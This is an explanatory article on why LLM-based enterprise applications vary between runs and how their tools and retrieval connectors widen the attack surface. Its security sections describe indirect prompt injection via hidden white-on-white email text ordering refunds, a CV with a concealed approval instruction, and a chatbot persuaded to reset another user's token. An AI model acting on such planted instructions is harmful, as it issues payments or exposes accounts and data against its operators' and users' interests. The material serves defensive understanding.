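# Non-determinism in enterprise applications built on language models, and the attack surface of their tools and retrieval connectors

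## How a language model changes an API-based enterprise application

An enterprise application is software that carries out part of an organisation's business, such as taking orders or answering customers. Most of these applications call other software through application programming interfaces (APIs). In a conventional application, programmers decide in advance which calls happen, in what order and under what conditions. Many organisations now leave some of those decisions to a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. They do this because customers write in their own words, and a model can turn "the kettle came with a cracked lid" into an order lookup even though no programmer anticipated that sentence.

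Letting a language model decide what an application does has two security consequences that people often confuse. The application may act differently on two runs of the same request, and text that an outsider wrote, in an email or a shared document, may influence what it does. A system can vary a lot between runs while giving attackers few places from which to reach the model, or vary little and give them many.

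### What defenders rely on in a conventional application

*Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines an API as a collection of commands, or endpoints, that operate on data and so determine how two pieces of software communicate. A call is one request to one endpoint, such as "return order 4471". The request follows a fixed format, and the endpoint returns a structured answer.

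Defenders of an API-based application know who is sending each request. The NIST guidelines recommend that every service authenticate and authorise both the software that sends a request and the person it acts for, whether the request comes from inside or outside the company network. Defenders also know what a legitimate request looks like, because a specification gives each field a type and a range. If the "name" field must hold a non-empty string of under 100 characters, the service can reject any other value before acting on the request.

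The calling program itself is open to inspection too. A reviewer can read the source code and list every route by which a web form leads to a refund. And tests repeat. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write a deterministic processing step as

$$s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the current state of the process, $x_k$ the input and $s_{k+1}$ the state that follows. The same state and the same input give the same successor, so a test that passed on Tuesday is evidence about Wednesday.

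In practice, though, companies lose track of their own APIs, and three of the ten entries in the industry's standard list of API risks concern authorisation. Type checks don't stop every attack either. Chandramouli and Butcher point out that a string of under 100 characters can still contain a database attack. But when something goes wrong in fixed code, developers can usually find the line responsible and correct it.

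### The parts of a model-driven application

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for each possible next token. A procedure called decoding uses those scores to choose one token to emit, and the cycle repeats. The model's context is everything it receives for one call: the developer's instructions, the conversation, document passages, descriptions of the available tools and any results those tools have returned.

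A tool call is a structured output that names a function and its arguments. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code, on the application's side or the provider's, carries out the request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the request's parts as an identifier, a tool name and an input object that conforms to the tool's schema. The application's services therefore still receive typed inputs, such as an order number and an amount in the right format for the refund service. Checking a request against the schema does not show why the model made it.

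A retrieval connector fetches text from a business system, such as a mailbox or a shared drive, and places it in the context. Tools and connectors together make an agent loop possible, in which the model proposes a call, the application runs it, and the result is added to the context for the next proposal. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) traces how enterprise products developed from interfaces that only completed a prompt, through retrieval, to tools and multi-step agents. It describes one execution as repeated rounds of three steps, $(i_k, \phi_k, r_k)$, where $i_k$ is the model's $k$-th run, $\phi_k$ is the tool call it proposes, and $r_k$ is the response. The rounds end when the model proposes no further call. Each call depends on all the text before it, including text that earlier calls brought in, whereas in conventional software a programmer would have written the list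 of calls.

Many applications now make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The MCP specification defines a host (the LLM application), clients inside it that hold the connections, and servers that supply tools, data and prompt templates. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides an interaction into three stages: the application discovers which functions a server offers, invokes one with parameters, and receives a result that may lead to more planning. In an example from the announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the call is an ordinary-looking web request that names the tool "search" and gives the argument "otters". The same announcement put downloads of the main MCP software kits at close to half a billion a month.

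### One refund, written two ways

Consider a customer-support assistant for an online shop. It reads incoming email, searches the shop's policy documents, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies. Before the shop had a model, a customer would have filled in a form, and code along these lines would have handled it:

```
order = orders.get(form.order_id, owner=session.customer)
if order.delivered and order.age_in_days <= 30:
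    refunds.create(order.id, order.total)
    mail.send(session.customer, "refund_confirmed")
else:
    mail.send(session.customer, "refund_refused")
```

There are two paths through this program. The form may have a comments box, and a customer may type anything at all into it, but no comment changes which line runs next. The model-driven version is shorter and much more general:

```
context = [instructions, tool_descriptions, email_text]
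repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a tool call:
        result = run(output.name, output.arguments)
        add output and result to context
    else:
        stop
```

Nothing in this code refers to refunds. Suppose the email reads: "My kettle, order 4471, arrived with a cracked lid. Can I have my money back?" On one run the model might search the policies for "damaged item", look up the order, refund £38 and send an apology. On another it might look up the order, skip the policy search and offer a replacement. A reviewer can learn little from the source code beyond which tools exist.

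Permissions also become less effective at limiting what an application does. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read email. It may use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, and the access check gives the same result in both cases.

Suppose the email also contains a paragraph, in white text on a white background, saying that a manager has approved full refunds on the customer's last ten orders and that the assistant should issue them at once. If the assistant does so, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from the user or developer. The sender doesn't need an account on the shop's systems. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot also began with an email.

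An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can put data into a system, influence it, or get data out of it. The assistant's attack surface includes the mailbox and any policy document that an outsider can edit, as well as the reply tool, through which an attacker can get data out. *LLMs in Applications*, a guide by the security-testing firm Include Security, centers on the question "what can the model access?" It assumes that anyone who can talk to the model can in some way reach whatever the model can reach, including data that the application never displayed. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical shop assistant whose order API returns hidden fields such as session identifiers. The old web page did not display these fields, but the model receives them in its context, so a customer can try to get them by asking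 for the "technical details" of an order.

The actions a model can take matter as much as the wording of an attack. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same string may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Connecting a second mailbox to the shop's assistant would enlarge its attack surface even if the model gave identical output on every run.

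### Non-deterministic, unpredictable, steerable

Writers on this subject use "non-deterministic" for at least three different properties, and the arguments are hard to follow until they come apart.

A system is non-deterministic if the same visible request can produce different outputs or actions on different runs. In language models, this variation comes from deliberate random sampling during decoding and from small numerical effects in the hardware and serving software. Not all of this variation matters. Mandl and colleagues propose comparing two results $y$ and $y'$ only on the properties that later steps use. They write this as a projection $\pi$ and call the results equivalent when $\pi(y) = \pi(y')$. For a shop's accounts, two results that issue the same £38 refund with differently worded apologies are equivalent, but a refund and a voucher are not.

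A system is unpredictable if nobody can tell what it will do with a new input without running it. A system can be unpredictable without being random. A cryptographic hash function always turns the same file into the same short string of digits, but nobody can foresee the string for a file they have not yet hashed. Include Security's guide describes a support chatbot that is allowed to reset a security token only for the token's owner. When a user named Eve asks it to reset Bob's token, it refuses. She then writes that Bob has requested the reset, and the chatbot performs it. This example does not depend on chance, because the two requests are worded differently and a fully repeatable chatbot could refuse the first and grant the second every time.

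Shi and colleagues also confuse randomness with unpredictability, in a more formal argument. They set out to prove that no checker can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will stay within its permissions. They construct an agent with instructions to simulate a computer program and to delete the system's files if, and only if, that program finishes. A perfect checker could then tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. They present this as a consequence of agents' probabilistic behaviour, but nothing in the construction is random, and the result also holds for arbitrary conventional programs. Defenders of conventional software avoid this problem in practice because they can inspect the particular program they intend to run.

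The white-on-white paragraph works because untrusted text can steer the assistant, which is a separate property from non-determinism. A prize draw is non-deterministic, but entrants cannot change the odds by what they write on their tickets. An assistant that obeyed the hidden paragraph on every run would be deterministic, and the attack would be more reliable than against an assistant that obeyed it only sometimes.

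A language model can be steered through its input because it receives instructions and data together. Older systems had a similar weakness. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, solved this by putting commands on a separate channel. Databases had a comparable problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Parameterised queries define the command first and pass the user's text separately, so the database engine cannot interpret that text as a command.

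Language models have no such second channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C explains that inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. Developers can make such an attack harder by marking off the untrusted text with delimiters or by training the model to give their instructions priority, but neither method gives the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

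Developers also can't simply tell the model to ignore every instruction in what it reads, because some of those instructions are useful. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a tool's documentation is text meant to change the agent's behaviour. They describe an agent that is asked to summarise a software issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and sensibly summarises both. The shop's customers also write "please send the replacement to my office", and the assistant should take that into account. The paper's writers distinguish a useful instruction from an attack by the text's source and how far it changes the task, but the model gets no reliable record of the source.

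### Two accounts of why the old security model fails

Christodorescu and colleagues put much of the blame on non-determinism. They start from the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Traditionally it consists of hardware and software that behave predictably, such as the processor flag that stops a computer from executing stored data as a program. An LLM in that role can give different answers to the same prompt because of random sampling, which they compare to building a defence on a processor flag that works only with some probability. If a monitor correctly refuses access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that moving control from fixed code to probabilistic decisions undermines the assumption that software behaves predictably.

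The 99% example shows only that an unreliable monitor is a bad one, whether or not the unreliability comes from chance. A monitor that always let through the same 1% of inputs would also be exploitable as soon as an attacker found one of them.

On the other account, the fault is the missing boundary between instructions and data. David C holds this view and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with its own privileges that an outsider can persuade it to use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) takes a similar view, describing how trusted and untrusted text enter the model as a single stream of tokens. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell the two kinds of text apart. It proposes treating the model as untrusted and enforcing the rules in the surrounding system.

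These are differences of emphasis more than rival camps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses the same eleven real attacks as Christodorescu and colleagues, who themselves list instruction-following from context as a separate difficulty alongside the probabilistic one. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, likewise count the mixing of instructions with data and non-determinism as two of five properties that break traditional security models. But by non-determinism they mean that execution paths emerge from the model's reasoning and cannot be analysed beforehand, which is unpredictability in the sense above. (Rajagopalan works for a security vendor whose platform the paper extends.)

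The accounts differ on what would help. If variation between runs is a main cause of the danger, forcing the shop's assistant to give the same output for the same input should remove a good share of it. But if the cause is the missing boundary, consistent output would make the attack more reliable, because the hidden paragraph that gets ten refunds approved today would get them approved again tomorrow.

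## Why the same prompt can give different outputs

Whether consistent output would protect the shop's assistant matters only if someone can achieve it. Setting a control called temperature to zero switches off the random choice of tokens but does not guarantee consistent output, although many developers believe it does. Small differences in arithmetic, which depend on the server's hardware and on how many other requests it is handling, can still change an answer. Developers can no longer set the temperature at all on several of the main commercial models.

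### From scores to a token

A model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, point out that this calculation contains no randomness. It is a long series of multiplications and additions that gives the same scores whenever the context, the model's weights (its learned numbers) and the exact sequence of operations are the same.

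Chance enters when decoding turns the scores into a choice. A function called softmax first converts each score $z_i$ into a probability $p_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their total makes the values add up to one. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the probability, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly across tokens.

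Suppose the shop's assistant has read the email about the cracked kettle and is about to name a tool. Treat each tool name as a single token, although real models usually split such names into several. The model gives look_up_order a score of 2, search_policies a score of 1 and issue_refund a score of 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so look_up_order gets 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. The same scores give these probabilities at other settings (rounding means that some rows don't add up to exactly one):

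| Setting | look_up_order | search_policies | issue_refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Greedy decoding | always | never | never |

Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token every time. Putting $T = 0$ into the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software usually decodes greedily when the temperature is set to zero.

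Many applications also trim the list of candidates before choosing. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. At temperature 1, the two leading tools total 0.91, so with $p = 0.9$ the decoder drops issue_refund and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of candidates.

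The decoder chooses by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided according to the three untrimmed probabilities. A number up to 0.67 selects look_up_order, one from there to 0.91 selects search_policies, and anything higher selects issue_refund. A draw of 0.42 therefore leads to an order lookup, and a draw of 0.80 leads to a policy search. A draw of 0.95 leads straight to a refund, and refunds would be chosen in about one run in eleven.

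The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting value, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence, so sampling can be repeated exactly. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and has both sample from the 50 most likely tokens at each step. Given the same prompt and seed, the two copies should write identical text on an ordinary processor with matching software.

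Without a fixed seed, two runs of the same prompt can diverge at any token, and the difference can affect everything after it because each token joins the context for the next. Even small chances of divergence add up quickly. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, only about 37% of sampled runs would choose it at every step. When the output is a tool call, a different token may lead to a different action.

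### Why greedy decoding can still vary

The same prompt often gives different outputs even under greedy decoding, which picks the highest-scoring token at each step instead of sampling at random. This happens because the token scores can shift slightly between runs.

Computers store most fractions only approximately, in what engineers call floating-point numbers, and round the result of each addition. The order of addition can therefore change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that many servers use to run language models. BF16 has no values between 1 and 1.0078125, so any result in that gap must round to one end or the other:

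$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \;\to\; 1.0078125$$

$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \;\to\; 1$$

In the first line, the two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is just enough to push the total past the midpoint. In the second line, each small number is added to 1 separately and lost to rounding. FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, gives the same answer in either order for these three numbers.

Each score in a language model is the result of many such additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) carries out in parallel. Low-level routines called kernels split a long sum into pieces and then combine them. The split depends partly on the shape of the data, which in turn depends on the batch, the group of requests the server processes together. Servers batch requests because it uses the hardware far more efficiently. As a result, the additions for the shop's email may happen in one order at three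 in the morning and in another at noon, when the server is busy.

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in 2025 that the common explanation for varying outputs, GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order, is incomplete. By Hydari and Iqbal's account of their work, the common kernels can give the same result every time for data of a fixed shape, but they lack batch invariance, which means the output for one request can depend on which other requests share its batch. Many servers add and remove requests as they generate tokens, so the batch can change in the middle of an answer.

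Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, used a control to separate the two explanations. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each text twice alone and once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs agreed on the top token at all 32,640 steps. Batching changed the top token at 62 of them, or 0.19%. The variation seems random to customers only because they can't see or control the batch.

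All 62 changes happened where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3% of steps. The largest shift in the gap was 0.086, so a lead of a whole point, like that of look_up_order, would not have been reversed. A small lead can be, as in an example from Yuan and colleagues. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same question gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Greedy decoding picked a different word in each run, so the rest of each answer was generated from a different context.

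In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs before the output text differs. They ran questions from a general-knowledge test 50 times, alongside other questions, on four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of GPU. They stopped comparing as soon as one run's text diverged, so the probabilities they compared always followed the same text. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly varied.

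The errors in the raw scores were about the same size everywhere, but softmax makes their effect on a token's probability depend on that probability. At temperature 1, a small change in the score of a token with probability $p$ changes its probability by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. This factor is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.01 for a token at 0.99, so the same rounding error moves the even choice about 25 times as far. Numerical variation affects sampled output as well as greedy output, because the probabilities shift before the decoder draws a token. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because the same random number can select a different token when the probabilities have changed.

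### How much difference the hardware makes

A change at one step in 500 can affect many answers, because an answer may run to hundreds or thousands of steps. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests on school-level mathematics problems, 53.8% of a small model's answers differed in at least one token between batch sizes of 1 and 32.

Yuan and colleagues ran a larger comparison, using greedy decoding throughout. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, under every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation across the twelve set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

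That figure overstates the usual effect, because the set has only 30 problems and a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. The text was much less stable than the score. In BF16, over 90% of the model's answers on the larger set diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of this divergence would be harmless in an application that checks only a final number.

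Precision is the best-established influence on the size of the errors. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format whose values are spaced eight times more finely, and found that the smallest shift in the scores was exactly eight times smaller in FP16. Over the same 32,640 steps, batching changed the top token 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32.

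The evidence on batch size is contradictory. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found that they varied more in smaller ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no change in typical error size between batches of 2 and 64. These studies used different models, hardware and measures of variation, so developers probably have no general rule to rely on.

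A test can also miss the problem because of the text length or batch size it happens to use. With texts of exactly 512 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's model gave identical scores at every batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 32 had no effect, but batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores at more than half of the steps.

### Changes inside a provider's service

Using a model over the internet adds further sources of variation. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few specialised sub-networks rather than the whole model. Hydari and Iqbal note that this routing isn't random, since the same input in the same batch can take the same route every time. But routing can interact with the rest of the batch and with how a server balances its load. For example, if a server limits how many tokens one sub-network handles at once, one customer's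 tokens could cause another customer's token to be sent elsewhere. This can change the result by more than a rounding error, because a different part of the model processes the token.

The provider may also replace the model or change the system around it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure. The change may be to the model's weights, a hidden system prompt, a safety classifier or the rules that route requests between models. Customers often call a model by an alias, a name that points to whichever version the provider currently recommends. The alias "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024 and has pointed to several versions in that time.

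Customers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated snapshot. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or versioned names, but only five document a name that customers can pin to a fixed snapshot. Only two publish which snapshots their aliases currently point to. None published information that would let an outsider confirm that the served model is the one described in its safety evaluation. Temperature zero and a fixed seed do not reduce this risk, because at most they reduce variation within one version.

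### What commercial services return

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models through a commercial API at temperature zero. The prompts ranged from "What is the capital of France?" to a haiku about the ocean and short Python functions. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One changed comma breaks an exact match, so Sonnet's lower rate doesn't mean that about 40% of its answers were wrong or meaningfully different. However, many of the prompts call for very short answers, which leave little room for variation.

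*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) examined whether the substance changes too. In October 2026, Suzuki sent 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own API and a cloud platform. Each prompt contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and a requirement for the model to assess. The model had to return a label (Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine), a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki repeated every request five times on each of two days, with temperature zero and a fixed seed wherever the service accepted them.

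All fourteen combinations of model and route returned differing output for at least one prompt, and twelve changed at least one label. The table gives a selection, counting the prompts out of 70 on which the five runs of the first day disagreed:

| Model and route | Temperature zero | Label | Cited passages | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | accepted | 4 | 11 | 31 |
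| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | rejected | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | rejected | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | rejected | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | ignored | 0 | 0 | 14 |

Only the two Haiku 4.5 rows measure variation at temperature zero. The Opus and GPT-6 models ran at their providers' default settings, so their figures probably include ordinary random sampling. The two Haiku rows used the same model version and request settings, yet the difference between them in cited passages and whole outputs is too large to be chance. The difference in labels, four changed against none, could be chance. Something in how the two companies serve the model evidently affects the results, but Suzuki measured from outside and doesn't claim to know what.

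Even when the label stayed the same, the evidence behind it could change between runs. In one example, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same prompt cited different studies from the same document and disagreed on whether the requirement was satisfied. Turning the models' reasoning down to its lowest setting made outputs less consistent in seven of the eight cases where Suzuki could try it. For GPT-6 Luna through the OpenAI API, the number of prompts with a changed label rose from 14 to 42.

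On each of two days, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt. But the label changed overnight for one prompt through one route and two prompts through the other, although the model's name stayed the same. A team that tested on only one day would have missed these changes.

Five repeats are too few to establish stability. By Suzuki's calculation, five identical runs rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run, so he could easily have missed a rare change where the table shows zero. Suzuki also works for a company that sells a deterministic alternative, which is a reason to want independent repetition, and the requests are simple for others to repeat.

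### Temperature and seed settings are disappearing

The usual advice to "set the temperature to zero" no longer works for many current models. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected both temperature and top-p, so the experiments had to use the provider's defaults. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 returned an error when the temperature was set to zero, while the older or smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 accepted it. Suzuki found that by October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 all rejected the setting.

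Google has handled the change differently. According to its documentation, which Suzuki cites, Gemini models from 3.6 Flash onward ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, but requests that set them still succeed. This is arguably worse for a developer than an error, because an old program that sets temperature to 0 will keep running as if the setting still worked.

Alibaba Cloud still accepts temperature, top-p and seed settings. *Separating Engineering Reasoning from DEXPI Serialization in LLM-Based Greenfield Surface-Process Design* (2026) used its hosted Qwen 3.8 Max with a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and a seed of 1234. According to the paper, setting the seed does not guarantee identical output.

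Other providers that offer a seed describe it as "best effort". *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) includes a small test of reproducibility. None of four comparable repeat calls to a hosted model, made through an intermediary at temperature 1 with the same seed, reproduced the original output. On a server that the researchers controlled, all 34 calls did. Four calls are very few, and the intermediary may have dropped the seed without reporting it. But a customer of such a service could not tell whether the seed had failed or had never reached the model.

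### What batch-invariant serving achieves and costs

An organisation that runs its own model can remove most of this variation with batch-invariant kernels. These add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so other requests no longer affect the result. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, has a batch-invariant mode in beta.

Suzuki tested batch-invariance mode on one GPU with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weights model from Google. He ran his 70 prompts five times, with eight senders submitting requests at once. With the mode on, all 350 outputs matched byte for byte the outputs he got by sending one request at a time. With it off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. This is the clearest evidence that batching causes the variation, because he changed only that setting.

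Batch invariance made Suzuki's run take 18% longer, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say that batch-invariant kernels and higher-precision layers about double the running time. The slowdown evidently depends on the software, the model and the load, and Suzuki's figure comes from a single server. Running everything in FP32 also roughly doubles both time and memory use, and it makes differences rare but still possible. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

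Only near-ties can flip, so another approach is to recompute only those. MarginGate, a system that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe, lets the server run at full speed and checks a token only when the two leading scores are close. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it had to check 18.56% of steps to make the full output repeatable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried training models to choose more decisively. This reduced token changes by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining changes occurred at score gaps as wide as before, so the training does not guarantee repeatable output.

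Batch invariance has limits. vLLM couldn't serve one of the three models that Suzuki tried, Qwen3.8-27B, in batch-invariant mode. Moving his full system, which also searches the documents for relevant passages, to a different type of GPU changed 34 of 776 labels, partly because the search returned different passages. Two machines with the new type of GPU gave identical results. When he changed a scheduling setting to reduce the amount of prompt text that the server processes in one step, with eight requests running at once, the output changed on more than 110 of the 776 assessments.

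An organisation that wants the same output next year therefore has to keep the model, the serving software, its settings and the type of GPU fixed. Customers of a commercial API can sometimes control the model version, but none of the rest. Suzuki concludes that, in practice, repeatable output is currently easier to get from open-weight models that organisations serve themselves.

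## How variation in output becomes variation in tool calls

An application that only displays a model's text can usually tolerate a changed word. In an agent loop, some of that text becomes calls to business systems, so a small difference in output can change what the application does. Some of these changes don't affect whether the application completes its task but do affect whether it breaks a security rule.

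### The agent loop as a state machine

A state machine describes a system as a series of states, with a rule for getting from each one to the next. Hydari and Iqbal describe the agent loop this way. The state at the start of a round has five parts: what the user wants, the conversation up to that point, any stored or retrieved material, the tools on offer, and the environment, which includes the order database and the clock. Each round then runs as follows:

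$$\text{state} \to \text{output} \to \text{action} \to \text{observation} \to \text{new state}$$

The model's output is only text until the application parses it into an action, such as a call to the refund service. The action returns an observation, which becomes part of the new state.

Suppose two runs start from the same email about the cracked kettle, and the decoder picks a different token when the model names its first tool:

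| Stage | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | look_up_order, 4471 | search_policies, "damaged item" |
| Action | Read the order from the database | Search the policy documents |
| Observation | Delivered nine days ago, £38 | "Offer a replacement if in stock" |
| New state | Context includes the order details | Context includes the policy passage |
| Next action | Refund £38 | Send a new kettle |

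After the first round, the two runs have different contexts, so they could continue to differ even if the model always chose the highest-scoring token from then on.

The changed token can also be part of an argument to the tool. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects records with the status "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another, so the same tool returns different records.

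In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-32B the same software issue twice at temperature zero. The two runs matched for 93 tokens. At token 94, the first run continued "Let me search" and the second "Let me check". The first then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

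### Variation from the surrounding software

The code around the model can also send identical outputs down different paths, and the path can depend on how busy a server is at the time. If a tool call is malformed, the application might repair it, call the model again or treat the text as an ordinary reply. If a service is slow, the application may time out, retry, switch to a fallback model or pass the case to a person.

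Retries are risky when a call changes something. Suppose the refund service pays out £38 but its confirmation arrives after the application has stopped waiting. The application returns a failure to the model, which generates a second refund call. Payment services often prevent a duplicate payment by recognising a repeated request identifier, but this fails if the application gives the second call a new identifier.

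Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested recovery by injecting faults such as timeouts, server errors and rate-limit refusals into tool and API calls with a probability of 20%. Most models completed nearly as many tasks as they did without faults. But a run that recovers from a fault may still make a different series of calls than a run without one.

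Live data has a similar effect. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that two runs can diverge even with deterministic decoding if their tools return different results. If the last replacement kettle sells between two runs, the assistant should act differently in the second.

### How small differences compound

Let $q_k$ be the probability that a second run repeats step $k$, given that it has repeated every step before it. The probability that it repeats all $n$ steps is

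$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

If each of ten steps has a 0.95 probability of matching the original run, the probability that all ten match is $P = 0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. About four runs in ten would therefore differ from the original at one or more steps. To repeat a ten-step run 95% of the time, the assistant would need a probability of about 0.995 at each step.

This calculation concerns the exact path, and different paths can end in the same refund. Real steps also aren't equally likely to vary. Across 60,000 runs by coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For one model, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 with greedy decoding (temperature 0). Even with greedy decoding, the share of tasks solved varied from run to run.

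### Measurements of tool-call consistency

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured variation in tool calls directly. The study used 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending a message, or scheduling a meeting. Each of six models ran every task ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so differences between runs had to come from the models or the services hosting them.

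Tool-sequence similarity compares the names of the tools in order. For two runs with sequences $s$ and $s'$, it is

$$1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(s, s')}{\max(|s|, |s'|)}$$

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. If one run looks up an order, issues a refund and sends an email, and another adds a policy search, the distance is 1 and the longer run has four calls. The similarity is therefore 0.75. Yagubyan averaged this over all pairs of runs and found a mean of 0.87.

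Argument consistency compares the calls at the same step in two runs. It divides the number of argument values they share by the number of distinct values across both:

$$\frac{|f \cap f'|}{|f \cup f'|}$$

Here $f$ and $f'$ are the sets of argument names with their values. The mean was 0.69. Yagubyan acknowledges that this measure also picks up some variation in the choice of tools, because one extra call misaligns every later step. The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 therefore probably overstates how much more the arguments vary than the tool names.

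Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" and 0.72 for the other tasks. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps. Yagubyan concludes that comparing the first two calls with a reference run would catch most inconsistent runs. But the runs were short, averaging 1.9 calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones, so they had few later steps at which to diverge. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence of how early runs would diverge for an agent that makes thirty calls.

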